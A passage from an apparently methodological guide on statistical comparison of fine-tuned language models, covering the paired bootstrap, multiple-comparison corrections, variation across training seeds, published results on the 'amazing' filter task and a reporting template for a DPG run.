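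For statistics without a simple formula, such as the share of the gap closed or pass@256, the cluster bootstrap works if the program takes both models' outputs each time it draws a prompt. At the end of each round, the program recomputes the difference between the models. If zero lies outside the middle 95% of these differences, the data are evidence that one model does better on prompts like these. Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is not a substitute for this test, because it ignores the correlation between their results on the same prompts.

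If a task has no prompts, as with "amazing", the two models' outputs can't be paired by prompt. In that case, most of the uncertainty in the ratio of pass rates comes from the model whose outputs pass less often. With 10,000 draws from each model, the 181-fold gain would have a 95% interval of about 120 to 270, nearly all because the base model would have only about 23 accepted outputs.

Kruszewski and colleagues apply a paired bootstrap to every pair of models and mark the differences with p below 0.05. Twenty-one models make 210 pairs for each measure, so about ten pairs would get a mark by chance even if all the models were equally good. A researcher can avoid this by choosing, before seeing the results, the one or two comparisons that matter. Otherwise, dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons keeps the chance of any false mark below 5%, but it makes real differences harder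 to detect.

### Why resampling can't replace training seeds

Resampling prompts holds the two trained models fixed, so it can't show how much the result would change after retraining them with a different random seed. A different seed changes the order of the prompts and the outputs sampled during training.

Suppose two methods are equally good, but the true score of a trained model varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A researcher trains one model with each method, and the paired bootstrap gives a standard error of one point for the difference. The measured difference has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 points, so the supposed 95% interval will exclude zero about half the time. Adding test prompts makes this error more frequent, because the interval narrows around the difference between these two particular models while the variation between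 runs stays the same.

The remedy is to train each method several times and treat each run's average score as one observation. The table gives the half-width of a 95% interval for the difference between two methods, using Student's t distribution and assuming that run averages have a standard deviation of two points:

| Runs per method | Half-width |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 points |
| 3 | 4.5 points |
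| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points |

Three runs are enough to confirm a large effect, such as a model collapsing onto a few sentences, but not a three-point lead. Confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs apply only to the prompts in the test. An interval for new prompts also has to resample the prompts, keeping each prompt's outputs from every run of both methods together. Runs that collapsed belong in the average, or at least in the report, because a method that fails one time in five requires extra training.

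### What published comparisons report

The papers behind much of this subject differ in what they measure and how often they repeat it:

| Work | Base rate | Distance and variety | Training | Repeats and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues (2021) | 1 in 1,000 for "amazing" | Forward KL to g, KL from the base model, repetition within and between texts | 30,000 updates | Three seeds in the test of replacing the sampler |
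| Korbak and colleagues (2022) | 1 in 10,000 for "amazing" | The same kinds of measure | Curves by number of draws in the batch-size test | Three seeds in the test of gradient noise |
| Kim and colleagues (2024) | 0.0023 and 0.005 | Forward KL before and after filtering, Self-BLEU, similarity of meaning | 800,000 and 1.5 million draws | No seeds or intervals in the text |
| Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) | 55.3% | Coverage, variety of lemmas and proof steps | 102,400 attempts | Bootstrap over problems, one model listed per setting |
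| Strozzi (2026) | 46.7% of easy tasks solved in eight attempts | Coverage at 64 attempts, number of distinct programs | Two retrainings | Four training runs |

For their 2021 translation experiment, Korbak and colleagues report the base rate, average forward KL and BLEU, so readers can see failures that the pass rate alone would not show.

The table lists training budgets in different units, so placing the results on a single efficiency curve also requires the batch sizes and the number of outputs per prompt. The base rates for "amazing" in GPT-2 differ tenfold, and intervals would probably not have explained that gap, so a report should also state the text length and sampling settings.

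KL(a′‖a), the distance from the base model, needs particular care. Korbak and colleagues mark lower values as better, but an untrained model scores zero. A model with acceptance rate A must have at least

A log(A/Z) + (1 − A) log[(1 − A)/(1 − Z)].

In the four-output example, this minimum is 0.83 nats for the balanced model and 1.54 for the drifted one. The balanced model's distance equals its minimum, but the drifted model's is 1.78 nats, so 0.24 nats come from changes that weren't needed to reach its acceptance rate. Reporting this excess would allow a fair comparison between models with different acceptance rates.

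Among papers from 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* handles uncertainty especially well. It uses five runs per condition and reports an interval for the difference between conditions. This makes its null result informative, because the interval rules out a large effect of stricter tests in that experiment. Strozzi's warning that four runs are too few is also more useful than a precise figure from one run.

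### A reporting template

The template below describes Kim and colleagues' warm-start DPG run on "amazing". "Calculated" marks figures worked out from the paper's numbers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma-2B |
| Filter | Accepts texts containing the string "amazing" |
| Prompts | None; each text begins from the start-of-text token |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, no truncation, 30 tokens |
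| Method | DPG, after fine-tuning on prompted outputs that passed |
| Sampling budget | 800,000 draws, including 10,000 prompted ones |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Adam, 0.0000141 |
| Draws per update | 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000; not stated which |
| Other settings tried | Not given |
| Checkpoint rule | Not given |
| Fresh draws for the final test | Not given |
| Base acceptance rate | 0.0023, from about a million draws |
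| Interval for the base rate | Not given; calculated, 0.0022 to 0.0024 |
| Trained acceptance rate | 0.416 |
| Draws and interval for the trained rate | Not given |
| Draws per accepted output | 435 before, 2.4 after (calculated) |
| Share of the −log AR gap closed | 86% (calculated) |
| KL(g‖g′) | 0.633 nats, possibly from a different run |
| Interval for KL(g‖g′) | Not given |
| Variety after filtering | Self-BLEU on word pairs 0.342, against 0.315 for g; not stated whether from this run |
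| Training seeds | Not given |
| Computing time and hardware | Not given |
| Code | Public |

Some of the missing entries would be easy to supply. Ten thousand fresh draws from the trained model would give its acceptance rate to within one percentage point, and one sentence would be enough to state the checkpoint rule. Repeating the training with four more seeds would take 3.2 million draws, about three times as many as the researchers drew from the base model to estimate distances from g.
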